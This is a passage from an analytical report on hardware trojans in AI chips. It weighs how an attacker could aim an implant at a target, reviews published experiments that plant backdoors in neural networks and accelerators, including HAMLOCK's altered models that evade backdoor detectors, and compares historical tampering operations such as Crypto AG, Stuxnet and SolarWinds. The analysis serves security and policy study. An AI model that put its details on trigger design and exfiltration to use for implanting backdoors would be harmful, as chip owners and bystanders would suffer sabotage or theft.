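The average is about the same in the last two rows. Mixing lots protects a buyer from having a sixth of its chips fail at once, but almost guarantees that every large buyer gets some altered ones. A company that mainly fears sabotage should prefer mixing, while one that mainly fears theft of its models might do better with whole lots. Mixing would also spread an accidental manufacturing fault among more customers.

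The main drawback of a lottery is probably delay, since the seller has to collect the chips before the draw. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, holding 100,000 chips for a week would cost nearly $4 million in interest at 5% a year. That is about 0.1% of their value, though customers who are short of GPUs might care more about the delay than the interest. A lottery doesn't protect against a trojan in every copy of a chip, or against one in a custom chip with only one buyer. With the H20, it would only have shuffled any altered chips among Chinese companies.

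Export enforcement needn't prevent a seller from assigning chips to customers by lottery, provided that the lottery includes only customers who may legally receive the same product. BIS needs a record of where each chip went, but an attacker at the foundry needs to know the chip's destination in advance. The seller could therefore hold the draw at the last moment and record the result immediately. Signed chip identities would help by letting the buyer check that the chips delivered were the ones drawn.

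Buyers can also take chips apart. Sampling one chip from every lot is much more efficient than sampling at random, as the earlier calculation showed. A buyer with 10,000 chips in whole lots has to destroy only about seven chips to check each lot it received. If the lots are mixed, its chips come from all 64 lots, so it has to destroy 64 chips, worth about $2.6 million at the same assumed price, or share the work with the other customers. Either way, it needs a trustworthy record of which lot each chip came from.

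Under the Chip Security Act, a chip destroyed for inspection may look like one that a smuggler has taken offline, because neither can answer a ping. An honest inspector would have to report it as destroyed, and anyone with access to those reports could see which lots the buyer had checked.

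## Can a trojan in every chip act only against the target?

An attacker who can't tell which chips the target will get could alter all of them. The trojan would then need a trigger that activates it only in the target's chips.

A trojan in every chip could affect many people besides its target. *Trustworthy Hardware*, by Karri, Rajendran and colleagues, cites a 2005 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimating that the US Department of Defense consumed only about 1% to 2% of the world's chips. If someone had put a trojan in every chip on Earth to attack the American military, 98% to 99% of the compromised chips would have belonged to others. For each chip in which the trojan was meant to act, the trigger would have had to stay off in 49 to 99 others.

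### What a trigger can tell apart

*Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) sorts triggers into time bombs, which go off after a large number of clock cycles, and cheat codes, which go off when the circuit receives a particular input or input sequence. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on. The trigger doesn't limit the choice of payload. The paper's case study includes six test circuits, three with time bombs and three with cheat codes. Each group includes a trojan that leaks data, one that blocks service and one that degrades the chip.

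The input for a cheat code can come in the data a user submits, in the model or software the owner loads, or in a message from the attacker. All of these reach the chip as ones and zeros, so aiming the trojan depends on who can deliver the input.

| What sets the trojan off | What it can distinguish | How the attacker reaches an isolated cluster | What could set it off by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
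| Elapsed time or amount of use | Old or busy chips from new or idle ones | No contact needed | Ordinary use, in everyone's chips |
| Input data | Users who process a certain pattern | Gets the pattern into data that the staff load | The same pattern in someone else's data |
| Model or software | Users of a certain model or program | Finds out what the cluster runs | Another owner running the same thing |
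| Message from outside | In principle, a single machine | Uses an insider, or an update that the staff carry in | A chance match |

Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, built a trojan that is triggered only by the number of images the chip has classified. They inserted it by tampering with the design software for a programmable chip, so their attack didn't involve a foundry. In the most damaging version, the trojan forces every answer into the same category from the fifth image onward. Accuracy fell from 93% to 10% on handwritten digits and from 84% to 10% on small photographs, the same as always guessing one of the ten categories. When the trojan interfered only with every fifth image, accuracy was 76% on the digits and 70% on the photographs. The software's own check missed the trojan because it tests a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reached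 five.

A time bomb goes off regardless of who owns the chip. If it counts how long the chip has worked, it would hit the busiest owners in AI data centers first. Suppose the trojan acts after the equivalent of two years of nonstop work. A bystander who keeps their chips busy 80% of the time would lose them after two and a half years, while a target who uses them 40% of the time would have them for five years and might replace them before then. A trigger set to a date would hit everyone at once, but only if the chip had a reliable way to tell the date. The advantage of a time bomb is that it works in a cluster with no outside connection.

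At the other extreme, the attacker triggers the trojan by sending it a message. UNM's *Hardware Trojans I* (2018), a set of lecture slides, describes a missile whose control chip receives encrypted commands by radio and stores them in a 32-bit register. An adversary transmits a code that makes the missile explode before it reaches its target. The attacker can pick the missile by choosing when and where to transmit. A GPU has no radio and receives all its data through the server it sits in, so the message would have to pass through the owner's network and software first. If the cluster is isolated from outside networks, someone would have to carry the message in.

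Input data falls in between. Anyone can type a sentence into a public chatbot, but a closed government cluster processes only what its staff give it. An attacker could hide a pattern in documents that the staff are likely to load, but other organizations may well load them too.

So an attacker can single out the target only with a trigger that requires contact with the target or knowledge of what it runs. The trigger that requires neither can't distinguish the target from anyone else.

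### The Berlin experiment

In *Evil from Within*, the best-known trojan experiment on an AI accelerator, the attacker alters the hardware first and chooses the victims later. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues released the study as a preprint in 2023 and published the final version at a security conference in 2024. Companies usually design and manufacture an accelerator before the model it will run exists, so a trojan that targets a particular model has to be programmable. The attacker adds a circuit that does nothing at first, then loads the instructions after the chip has been delivered. The researchers write that an attacker might put the trojan in every car of a certain kind but arm it only in selected cars.

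They tried this on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on a programmable chip and used to recognize German traffic signs. When a stop sign carried a square pattern covering 6.25% of the image, the trojan was supposed to make the system read it as a right-of-way sign. The trojan replaced 30 of the model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as they entered the accelerator. The copy of the model in the computer's memory stayed intact, so checking that copy would not have revealed the change.

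The attack succeeded 78% of the time, and replacing more parameters raised this to at most about 83%. On ordinary images the model was still about 94% accurate, the same as without the trojan. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

The researchers describe the 30 parameters as 0.069% of the total, but this seems to be their share of the network's last layer, which connects 1,024 units to 43 kinds of sign and so has about 44,000 parameters. The earlier layers of this network, VGG-16, have at least 14 million more. The trojan therefore replaced fewer than one in 400,000 of the network's parameters, a much smaller share than 0.069%.

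The trojan makes a car misread a stop sign only if someone has armed the car's chip, the car is running the expected model, and the sign carries the pattern. Bystanders are therefore well protected. But the attacker has to do more work for each victim, because he must obtain the model the victim runs and then reach the victim's device to load the replacement parameters. In the preprint, Warnecke and colleagues suggest using a wireless update or a dishonest repair shop, or breaking into the car at night. None of these has an easy equivalent in a guarded data center with tens of thousands of chips, though an attacker who controlled its management software might reach many of them at once.

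The experiment also didn't include a hidden way to load the replacement parameters, which is one of the harder parts of the attack. The researchers loaded them by reprogramming the whole chip, which isn't possible with a GPU or a TPU. An attacker would have to build a hidden loading mechanism into those chips, and an inspector might find it. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack carries over to Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture, but they didn't test this. Their trojan also identified the model's parameters by memory address. If a different model used the same addresses, the trojan would presumably alter that one too, so the experiment doesn't fully demonstrate a trigger that responds to only one model.

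### Half in the model, half in the chip

In *HAMLOCK*, the attacker makes small changes to the model so that up to three of its internal signals become unusually strong when an image contains a chosen pattern. A circuit in the chip monitors those signals and changes the model's answer when they are strong. Without the circuit, the altered model still gives the right answer. The attacker doesn't need to load anything into the chip after delivery.

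On tasks ranging from handwritten digits to photographs in 1,000 categories, the pattern caused the chosen wrong answer at most 0.6% of the time on clean hardware and 93% to 100% of the time on tampered hardware. Two backdoor detectors missed every altered model. The success rate stayed at about 90% or more after several kinds of light retraining. The added circuit used at most 0.1% of the accelerator's area and 3.4% of its power, according to estimates from chip-design software for a 45 nm process.

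An attacker who has altered every chip can use the altered model to pick out the target. Owners of the same chip who run other models would be safe unless those models produced the same signals by chance. The difficulty is getting the altered model to the target. *HAMLOCK* considers a victim who downloads it from a public site and one who gives his own model to a dishonest hardware supplier. Anybody can download a public model, so the first route could also reach bystanders. In the second, the supplier already knows who the customer is, so he could put the trojan in that customer's chips alone.

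Neither situation resembles that of a large AI company that trains its own model and runs it on its own machines. *HAMLOCK* is also about small specialized chips for devices such as sensors and vehicles, and it explicitly excludes GPUs.

An attacker can also alter only the model. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) exploits slight differences in how GPUs round numbers. In a calculation whose exact answer is 1, an A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. The researchers adjusted an image classifier until one chosen image was almost a tie between two categories. They could then make the classifier give one answer for that image on one type of GPU and a different answer on another. This worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of GPUs they tried except an A100 and a partitioned A100, which gave identical results for one of the three models.

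This attack needs no tampered chip, but it can tell only types of chip apart, not their owners. It might have singled out China when Nvidia sold the H800 only there, although Möller and colleagues tested neither the H800 nor the H20. It would be of little use with the H200, which has buyers around the world.

### From traffic signs to language models

All four experiments used image classifiers, most of them small. Large language models differ in ways that make a precise attack harder, but none of the experiments included one, so how much harder is a matter of judgment.

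One difference is how often the model changes. Warnecke and colleagues retrained three classifiers slightly and found that the replacement parameters still worked roughly 80% to 90% of the time. But their trojan was meant to act only when the original model was running, so they suggest having it accept a model whose parameters match approximately. This would help with a minor update, but not when a company trains a new model from scratch, as the leading developers do regularly, because the new model may keep none of the old parameters. The chips may stay in use through several such models, so an attacker would have to steal each one and reprogram the trojan, or settle for a trigger that didn't depend on the model. During training, the parameters change at every step, so there is no fixed model to match.

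Large models also run on many chips at once. Even if every chip is altered, each one handles only part of the model, and the operator's software can divide the model differently the next time. A trojan can change a classifier's answer by adjusting a final score, but a language model produces its answer a piece at a time, so making it give a particular false answer could take many coordinated changes. Making it fail is probably much easier. In the University of Toronto experiment described earlier, flipping a single bit ruined an image model. An attacker who wants precision may therefore have to rely on the trigger for it and accept a payload that simply breaks the model.

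Shared software is another problem, because most users of Nvidia's chips rely on the same Nvidia libraries for basic calculations. The instructions that reach a GPU may therefore look much the same whether the user is OpenAI or ByteDance. The model being run would identify the user better, but a public model is less useful for this because many others can run it. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so an attacker could study them and try to build a trojan that responds to them, but that trojan would act against anyone who ran those models, including American companies. A secret model that only its developer runs would identify the victim almost perfectly, but the attacker would have to steal it first, and the theft alone might give him what he wanted.

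### Sabotage and theft

A saboteur needs to stop the right machines at a useful moment and may not need to receive any data from them. A thief also has to get information out, which could be harder in an isolated cluster than triggering the trojan.

How hard the theft is depends on what the attacker is stealing. A trojan that leaks 1,000 bits a second could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years. At a billion bits a second, the model would take a little over two hours, but the traffic would have to leave through the owner's network, where someone might notice it.

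The trojan that Perez and Pagliarini built leaked its key through changes in power consumption, so it needed no network. But someone would still have to get close enough to measure the power, and a person that close may not need a trojan. For example, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* mentions the Hermes Attack, which can extract an entire model by intercepting unencrypted traffic between a GPU and the rest of the computer.

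Hitting the wrong victim is less of a problem for a thief than for a saboteur. If the thief's trojan sends him data from an appliance maker, he can ignore it, and the company may never find out. But the company's engineers will investigate if a saboteur's trojan shuts down their cluster. The thief still needs a narrow trigger, mainly to avoid discovery, because a network administrator would eventually notice if a million chips were sending out data.

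### How often would it go off by accident?

A trigger that looks extremely improbable on one chip can be quite likely somewhere in a large fleet. Suppose that a trojan acts when *b* particular bits appear together, and that the data are random. Each test then has a 1 in 2^*b* chance of matching by accident. If each of *M* chips makes *N* tests, the expected number of accidental activations is

*NM* / 2^*b*.

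A chip trying a billion 64-bit patterns a second would take 585 years to try them all, as calculated earlier. A fleet of 585 such chips would make the same number of tests in one year, so it would have about one accidental activation a year. A million chips would have about 1,700 a year, or one every five hours.

| Bits in the trigger | One chip | 1,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
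| 32 | 7.3 million a year | 7.3 billion a year | 7.3 trillion a year |
| 64 | 0.0017 | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| 72 | 0.000007 | 0.007 | 7 |
| 80 | 0.00000003 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |

The missile in the lecture slides has a 32-bit register, which would be far too short a trigger for a GPU. At a billion tests a second, a single chip would trigger by accident about every four seconds. The same length could be adequate in a missile, because far fewer values would be tested. If 1,000 missiles each received one random command a second for an hour, there would be only 3.6 million tests, and the chance of any accidental trigger would be less than 0.1%.

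An attacker would need about 67 bits for a single chip, or 87 for a million chips, to keep the chance of even one accident in five years to about 1 in 1,000. Each doubling of the fleet requires one more bit. If each of the 132 active blocks of an H100 made its own tests, the attacker would need about seven more bits. These are small additions to a chip with billions of transistors, so if data really were random, an attacker could make accidents arbitrarily rare.

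Real data are far from random. Long runs of zeros are common, and many owners process the same web pages, test files and public models. A pattern that occurs naturally may turn up much more often than the formula predicts, while a very unnatural one may never turn up. Accidental triggers would also tend to come in groups. The formula treats them as separate events, but if a popular file contains the pattern, every chip that processes the file could act on the same day. Factory tests are especially risky for the attacker because the same test data go through every chip before anyone has bought it.

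The published experiments can't show how rare accidental activations would be. *HAMLOCK* reports the same accuracy on ordinary images with and without the tampered hardware, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy could match that closely even if the trojan activated by accident on, say, one image in 2,000. At that rate, a service that handled a billion requests a day would have half a million accidental activations.

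An attacker can require several conditions at once, which makes an accidental trigger much less likely if the conditions are independent. *HAMLOCK* describes a trojan for a self-driving car that needs both a certain road sign and fog. But each added condition can also keep the trojan off when the attacker wants it on. The versions of *HAMLOCK* that relied on one internal signal succeeded every time, while the version that required three succeeded 93% to 97% of the time on everything except handwritten digits. This fits the expected trade-off, but the designs differed in other ways too, so the extra signals may not account for the whole difference. The attacker also can't test the trojan on the target's cluster without risking discovery, so he may not learn that his conditions were too strict until the attack fails.

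### The chips that stay quiet

An attacker with a good enough trigger could probably keep the immediate damage from a fleet-wide implant fairly narrow, as some software attacks have done. But every bystander's chip would still contain the whole trojan.

Any of those bystanders could discover the trojan, including a buyer the attacker had never thought about. Warnecke and colleagues think taking chips apart to look for trojans is impractical, even for a state that wanted to check many samples, but an inspector needs only one sample when every copy carries the trojan.

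The attacker also couldn't easily withdraw the trojan if the target switched to another chip or the political situation changed. A software update might block a known trigger, but it can't remove the circuit. Until the owners retire the chips, the attacker and anyone else who learns how to trigger the trojan can still use it.

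## How well have earlier tampering operations stayed on target?

No foundry trojan has been confirmed in an AI chip, so the best practical evidence on how well attackers can choose their targets comes from tampering with other products. Over the past 70 years, spies and saboteurs have altered cipher machines, routers, pagers and software updates, and enough is public about eight of these operations to compare them. The important points of comparison are how the attacker singled out the target, how many devices carried the change, how many of those the attacker acted on, whom else the operation harmed, and how it became public.

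### One seller, one buyer

In 2022 Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, began developing a pager with explosives hidden in its battery. It planned to sell the pagers to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group and political party in Lebanon. Two retired agents describe the operation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Mossad set up shell companies, made the pagers itself under a license from the Taiwanese brand Gold Apollo, and hired the saleswoman Hezbollah was used to dealing with, who didn't know she was working for Mossad. The advertising also attracted other people, and Mossad put them off by quoting high prices.

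Hezbollah got a much better offer than other prospective buyers. *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters account carried by The Times of Israel, describes a salesperson who kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's buyer gave in. Gold Apollo's website showed the model, but customers couldn't order it there directly. Mossad therefore controlled who could get one of these pagers, and it knew the customer before it built them. A foundry insider who tampers with a merchant GPU can't control who gets it.

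CBS puts the number of pagers in Hezbollah members' pockets at about 5,000, while *Survivors of Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover* (Mroue and El Deeb, 2025) cites a Hezbollah official who said the group had ordered 15,000, received 8,000 and handed out nearly half. On either count, thousands of the delivered pagers weren't in anyone's pocket when Mossad set them off on September 17, 2024. Turkish authorities seized another 1,300 at Istanbul's airport, in a cargo declared as food choppers, after a tip from Hezbollah, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Turkey thwarted remote pager attack in Lebanon, officials say*. If these 9,300 were all the pagers that Mossad shipped, about 14% never reached Hezbollah, though the pagers were no longer a secret by the time of the seizure.

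The New Arab's *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah still reeling* reports that Lebanon's health ministry counted 12 dead and more than 2,750 injured that day. Two of the dead were children and two were healthcare workers. The next day Mossad set off booby-trapped walkie-talkies, killing another 30 people. Hezbollah had bought more than 16,000 of the devices.

Israeli officials have said that they sold the pagers only to Hezbollah members and that tests had ensured a blast would harm only the person holding the pager. But Hezbollah also runs hospitals and other civilian services. In Middle East Eye's *Year after Israel pager attacks Lebanon survivors rebuild*, Ramzi Kaiss of Human Rights Watch notes that the pagers belonged to employees of various Hezbollah institutions, not necessarily its military. L'Orient Today's *One year on, scars of the Hezbollah pager attack* describes how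 a pager blinded Neife Awad, then the head of housekeeping at a Beirut hospital. Mroue and El Deeb met a 12-year-old boy who lost an eye after picking up his father's pager. Mossad chose the buyer accurately but couldn't choose who would be holding each pager. Similarly, an attacker who knows who owns a chip may not know who uses it.

### Two versions of the same machine

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, sold to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, used classified histories from the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, to show that the two agencies had secretly owned the company since 1970. Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products. It sold secure machines to friendly governments and sold everyone else machines whose encryption the US National Security Agency (NSA) could break.

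This worked because a foreign ministry orders cipher machines from the manufacturer under its own name and doesn't normally resell them. Crypto AG could even target individual customers. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* recounts that after Italy and Egypt found the weakness in one model, the company fitted each customer's machines with a different algorithm, and the NSA could still read the traffic from all of them.

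The NSA read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and estimated that it would have read 29% or less without Crypto AG. But the Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought from it, so however well the operation sorted its customers, it did not cover America's main adversaries.

Most of the Crypto AG operation's sorting errors reduced the traffic it could read. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, fixed the weak encryption in Syria's machines, and the NSA could no longer read them. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't break it, and the company built 50 machines with it before managers noticed. It sold those machines to banks. Neither engineer was a double agent. Crypto AG had kept the secret from most of its staff, so some of them strengthened encryption that was meant to stay weak. A foundry that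 hid a split production run from its own engineers would run the same risk.

The weakened machines also reached many American allies, but mostly on purpose. Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020) reports that NATO countries and Switzerland got the secure machines. That was the original agreement, but the list of countries that got secure machines later excluded Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey. The BND objected to selling weak machines to allies, while American officials often wanted to send them to anyone who could be fooled into buying them.

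The owners also could not keep the weakness to themselves. Argentina's navy discovered it in 1979 and accepted a supposed fix, but according to Crypto Museum, the navy's actual aim was to use the weakness to read its neighbors' messages. Crypto Museum also says the Dutch navy helped Britain break Argentina's ciphers in the 1982 Falklands War after the NSA had refused to help. But Miller, relying on the CIA's history, says the United States did pass intelligence to Britain.

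In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the operation and held him for nine months. At least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts in the scandal that followed, but Iran resumed buying almost at once. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

### Opening the box on the way

The CIA and Mossad could choose their victims because they controlled the seller. The NSA has also reached chosen targets by altering particular shipments from companies it didn't control. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article that became public in 2014, describes the method. The agency intercepts servers and routers on their way to a target, takes them to a secret location, installs implants that will later make contact over the network, and repacks them for delivery.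 Officials used the same approach to choose which AI server shipments to hide trackers in.

The newsletter calls these operations "some of the most productive" of the NSA unit responsible, but gives no total, so outsiders cannot calculate their coverage or spillover. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) quotes another NSA document that defines supply-chain operations as "modifying equipment in a target's supply chain", which suggests that the NSA normally selected equipment by its recipient. In the newsletter's one example, an implant first made contact several months after the interception. A less redacted copy identifies the customer as Syria's state telecommunications company. The equipment went to the intended customer, but it gave the NSA traffic it had not expected, because the NSA knew that the equipment was for the country's internet backbone but not that the mobile phone network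 ran over it too.

### Software that picked out its victims

Three other operations resemble a fleet-wide implant. The attackers spread their code widely and relied on some form of recognition to confine its effects.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The plant's control network had no internet connection, and *Stuxnet*, a case study of the attack, concludes that the worm probably entered on a USB drive. Symantec, an American security company, counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The worm did physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and at least 33 motor drives, from either of two manufacturers, running at the high frequencies that centrifuges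 need. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

In the 2018 ShadowHammer attack, intruders put a backdoor into ASUS Live Update, which updates the software on ASUS laptops. Kaspersky, the Russian security firm that discovered the attack, found that more than 57,000 of its customers had installed the altered program, and estimated the total at over a million. The backdoor checked each computer's MAC address, an identifier normally unique to one network adapter, against a built-in list. Kaspersky recovered about 600 addresses. Only a computer on the list would fetch the next stage of the attack, which Kaspersky never obtained because the attackers had already shut down their server.

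The SolarWinds attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, chose their targets manually. In 2020 they hid code in updates to Orion, a program that large organizations use to manage their networks. The code lay idle for up to two weeks and then sent the attackers the name of the network it was on, which they used to decide whom to pursue. SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the altered update. The White House later said the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one in 165 of those customers.

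ShadowHammer's list was narrower still, at about one address per 1,700 estimated installations. These ratios require more selectivity than the 49 to 99 bystanders per target in the earlier example of a trojan in every chip on Earth. So software can stay inactive on a very large number of machines that aren't targets.

Malware on bystanders' machines could still expose the operation. A small Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. Kaspersky found ShadowHammer while using a new method to scan its customers' machines. In the SolarWinds attack, by contrast, thousands of bystanders ran the altered program for months without raising the alarm, and it was discovered by FireEye, a security company the attackers had chosen to steal from.

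These attackers' targets were also easier to recognize than a GPU trojan's would be. SolarWinds' customers had network connections over which the code could send information back to the attackers. Natanz had an unusual collection of equipment, whereas AI clusters in rival countries may contain identical servers. A GPU's serial number could in principle identify a target as a MAC address does, but an attacker who wanted to build a list of victims into the circuit would have to do so before the serial numbers existed.

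### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware began scrambling computers in Ukraine beyond recovery. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia's military. The malware arrived through altered updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies use to file their taxes, so the first infections were fairly well targeted at one country.

From there it copied itself across company networks, using stolen passwords and a Windows exploit that had leaked from the NSA. Those networks extended beyond Ukraine. Microsoft saw it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries, including Russia, where the state-controlled oil company Rosneft reported an attack but said its oil production had continued on a backup system. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the White House estimated the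 worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

ESET, a Slovak security company, found that the attackers' backdoor in M.E.Doc collected the registration number that identifies each organization doing business in Ukraine. The attackers could have used those numbers to choose individual companies, as the SolarWinds attackers later used network names, but they instead released a program that spread without checking where it was. It is unclear whether they misjudged how far it would spread or didn't care.

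### The constant in Juniper's firewalls

The attackers behind NotPetya lost control of where their code spread. Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that devices use to make encryption keys, posed a different danger, which was that unintended parties could exploit its weakness.

Dual EC relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out which number someone used is practically impossible. Suppose that whoever chooses the points secretly picks a number *d* and sets

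*P* = *dQ*.

Anyone who knows *d* can use a small amount of the generator's output to calculate the generator's next internal state and predict the numbers that follow. *P* and *Q* look ordinary to everyone else. Replacing *Q* with a point made from a different secret number transfers this ability from whoever knows *d* to whoever knows the new number.

Some of what happened at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, is well established. The company used Dual EC in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, but with its own *Q* instead of the published standard's. A programming error exposed output that a second generator was supposed to disguise. In 2012 someone changed *Q* without authorization, and Juniper disclosed the tampering only in December 2015. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) reconstructed these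 changes from old versions of the software. They then inserted a *Q* whose secret they knew and decrypted a connection the firewall should have protected.

The intruder almost certainly knew the secret behind the new *Q*, because the change would otherwise have been pointless, but no public evidence shows whose traffic the intruder read. The belief that the NSA had planted a backdoor in the Dual EC standard rests on the agency's role in designing it and on press accounts of documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Nobody has shown that the NSA, or anyone else, knew the secret behind Juniper's original *Q*. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC at the Pentagon's urging and that Chinese hackers made the change, but Juniper hasn't confirmed either point.

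The common story that one spy agency stole another's backdoor is therefore uncertain. But the intruder didn't have to build a backdoor from scratch. Because of an error already in the software, replacing one constant was enough to potentially gain access to every firewall that installed the update.

### The eight operations compared

| Operation | How the attacker chose | Devices carrying the change | Devices acted on | Others affected | Outcome |
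|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | By customer, at the factory | No published total; customers in over 120 countries | By about 1980, the NSA could read 96% of intercepted traffic from the electronic models | Allies, mostly on purpose | Ran until 2018; fully exposed in 2020 |
| NSA interception | By shipment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Leaked in 2014 |
| Pagers | By buyer, through a controlled seller | About 8,000 delivered | About 4,000 to 5,000 in use | Relatives, children, hospital staff | Detonated in 2024 |
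| Stuxnet | By industrial equipment | About 100,000 computers | Those at one plant | Owners who had to remove the worm | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges destroyed; found in 2010 |
| ShadowHammer | By a list of about 600 addresses | Over 1 million (estimate) | Unknown | Owners who had to update | Found in 2019 |
| SolarWinds | By hand, after the code reported back | Under 18,000 customers | About 110 organizations | Thousands that had to investigate | Found in 2020 |
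| NotPetya | By country, at the start only | Unknown; 65 countries | Every machine it could damage | Companies worldwide, including in Russia | About $10 billion in damage |
| Juniper | Probably by whose traffic the intruder could intercept | Every firewall with the altered software | Unknown | Unknown | Disclosed in 2015 |

### Is precise aiming possible?

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argue in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (2017) that precise targeting is possible, at least with software. They require that the attacker be able to direct the weapon at designated targets and that the weapon do little significant harm to anyone else. This takes careful design and detailed intelligence about the target, usually far more intelligence than a bombing raid would need. In their ideal case, the attacker knows the serial numbers of the target's components. ShadowHammer's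 list of addresses came close to that a year later.

Stuxnet is their main example. If only physical damage counts, it clearly meets both conditions, but it looks less precise by the measures that matter for chips. At least 40% of the infected computers were outside Iran, and most of those in Iran can't have been at Natanz. The pagers met the first condition and arguably failed the second, because Mossad could direct them to a buyer but couldn't spare the buyer's children.

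Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, objected that an early draft of that paper used "cyber weapons" for both spying and attack. The published version defines the two separately, although it still lists stealing information among a weapon's possible payloads. The distinction matters when judging these cases because the SolarWinds operators, who were spying, could leave an uninteresting network alone with little immediate harm to its owner. NotPetya's operators had no such option, because damage was the first thing their victims noticed.

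Bellovin, Landau and Lin, writing before NotPetya, claim only that some cyber weapons can be precise, so NotPetya doesn't refute them. But it does show that being able to aim an attack isn't enough to keep it on target. Their argument assumes an attacker who wants to avoid wider damage, either on principle or to stay hidden, and the NotPetya attackers didn't want that enough, if they wanted it at all.

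They are more pessimistic about what happens to a weapon afterwards. Someone may find a weapon planted in advance and recover it intact, and its owner may never learn of the discovery. They suggest encrypting the important part of the code with a key derived from the target's own machines, so that anyone who finds it elsewhere can't read it. They also suggest that the attacker reveal the vulnerability after the operation so that potential victims can repair it.

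### The operations nobody has found

These eight cases are a biased sample. People learned of them because something exploded, a security company noticed strange code, or someone leaked a document. An operation that altered six routers for one embassy and then stopped would probably not be in the table. The public record therefore probably contains too many operations that spread widely and too few that were small and well aimed. It may also leave out failures, such as altered equipment that went to the wrong buyer and never did anything.

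Several accounts suggest that much is missing from the public record of tampering operations. Miller reports that the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and propped up a third, but the documents he saw give no details of either. The Jerusalem Post writes that many separate equipment-tampering operations were under way in Iran after 2002. In Israel Hayom's *Ex-Mossad chief says pager operations extend to every country you can imagine* (2025), Yossi Cohen, a former head of Mossad, claims that "treated equipment" is in place in "all the countries that you can imagine". According to JNS's *Pager operations extend to every country you can imagine, ex-Mossad chief says*, Cohen developed the method between 2002 and 2004, and Israel used it against Hezbollah in the 2006 war.

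Cohen offered no proof, and as a former spy chief, he has good reason to make Israel's enemies distrust everything they buy. But Crypto AG's secret owners kept most of their operation hidden for about 50 years, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to doubt Cohen. The eight cases show what is possible, but we can't use them to estimate what share of tampering operations stay on target.

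### What doesn't carry over to AI chips

The most selective operations depended on knowing the buyer. Mossad had one customer for its pagers, and Crypto AG's customers ordered under their own names. Among AI chips, only a custom design with a single owner comes close to giving an attacker that knowledge, because a merchant GPU has many buyers. The NSA's method could target a particular shipment of GPUs but could not change their circuits.

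The attackers who relied on software could also revise it after release. Bellovin, Landau and Lin note that Stuxnet's controllers produced several versions as they learned more about Natanz. The worm also had a built-in date, June 24, 2012, after which it would stop spreading. An attacker who puts a trojan in every copy of a GPU could include an expiry condition too, but couldn't correct it after manufacture.

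Defenders had similar advantages. ASUS released a clean update. Within days of the SolarWinds discovery, FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy took over the address the code contacted and used it to switch off many of the remaining copies. Juniper first restored its original *Q* and later removed Dual EC altogether. A skilled engineer could correct one of Crypto AG's portable machines by replacing three memory chips. The only comparable repair for a trojan in a GPU's main die is to replace the processor.

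That also undermines the second precaution Bellovin, Landau and Lin propose. If an attacker revealed a trojan after using it, the other altered chips would still carry it, and everyone else would know where to look for it.

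## Would a fleet-wide implant reach the attacker's own AI clusters?

A trojan in every Nvidia GPU would reach the attacker's own clusters if the attacker were the United States or China. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips probably supplied about 60% of the AI computing power in China and about two thirds of it in the rest of the world. A trojan in Google's TPUs would have been almost entirely outside China, and one in Huawei's accelerators almost entirely inside it.

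### One foundry for four of the five big designers

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, and TSMC makes nearly all of the world's supply.

| Designer | Who makes the processor dies | Who packages them | Where the memory comes from | Main users |
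|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Many buyers |
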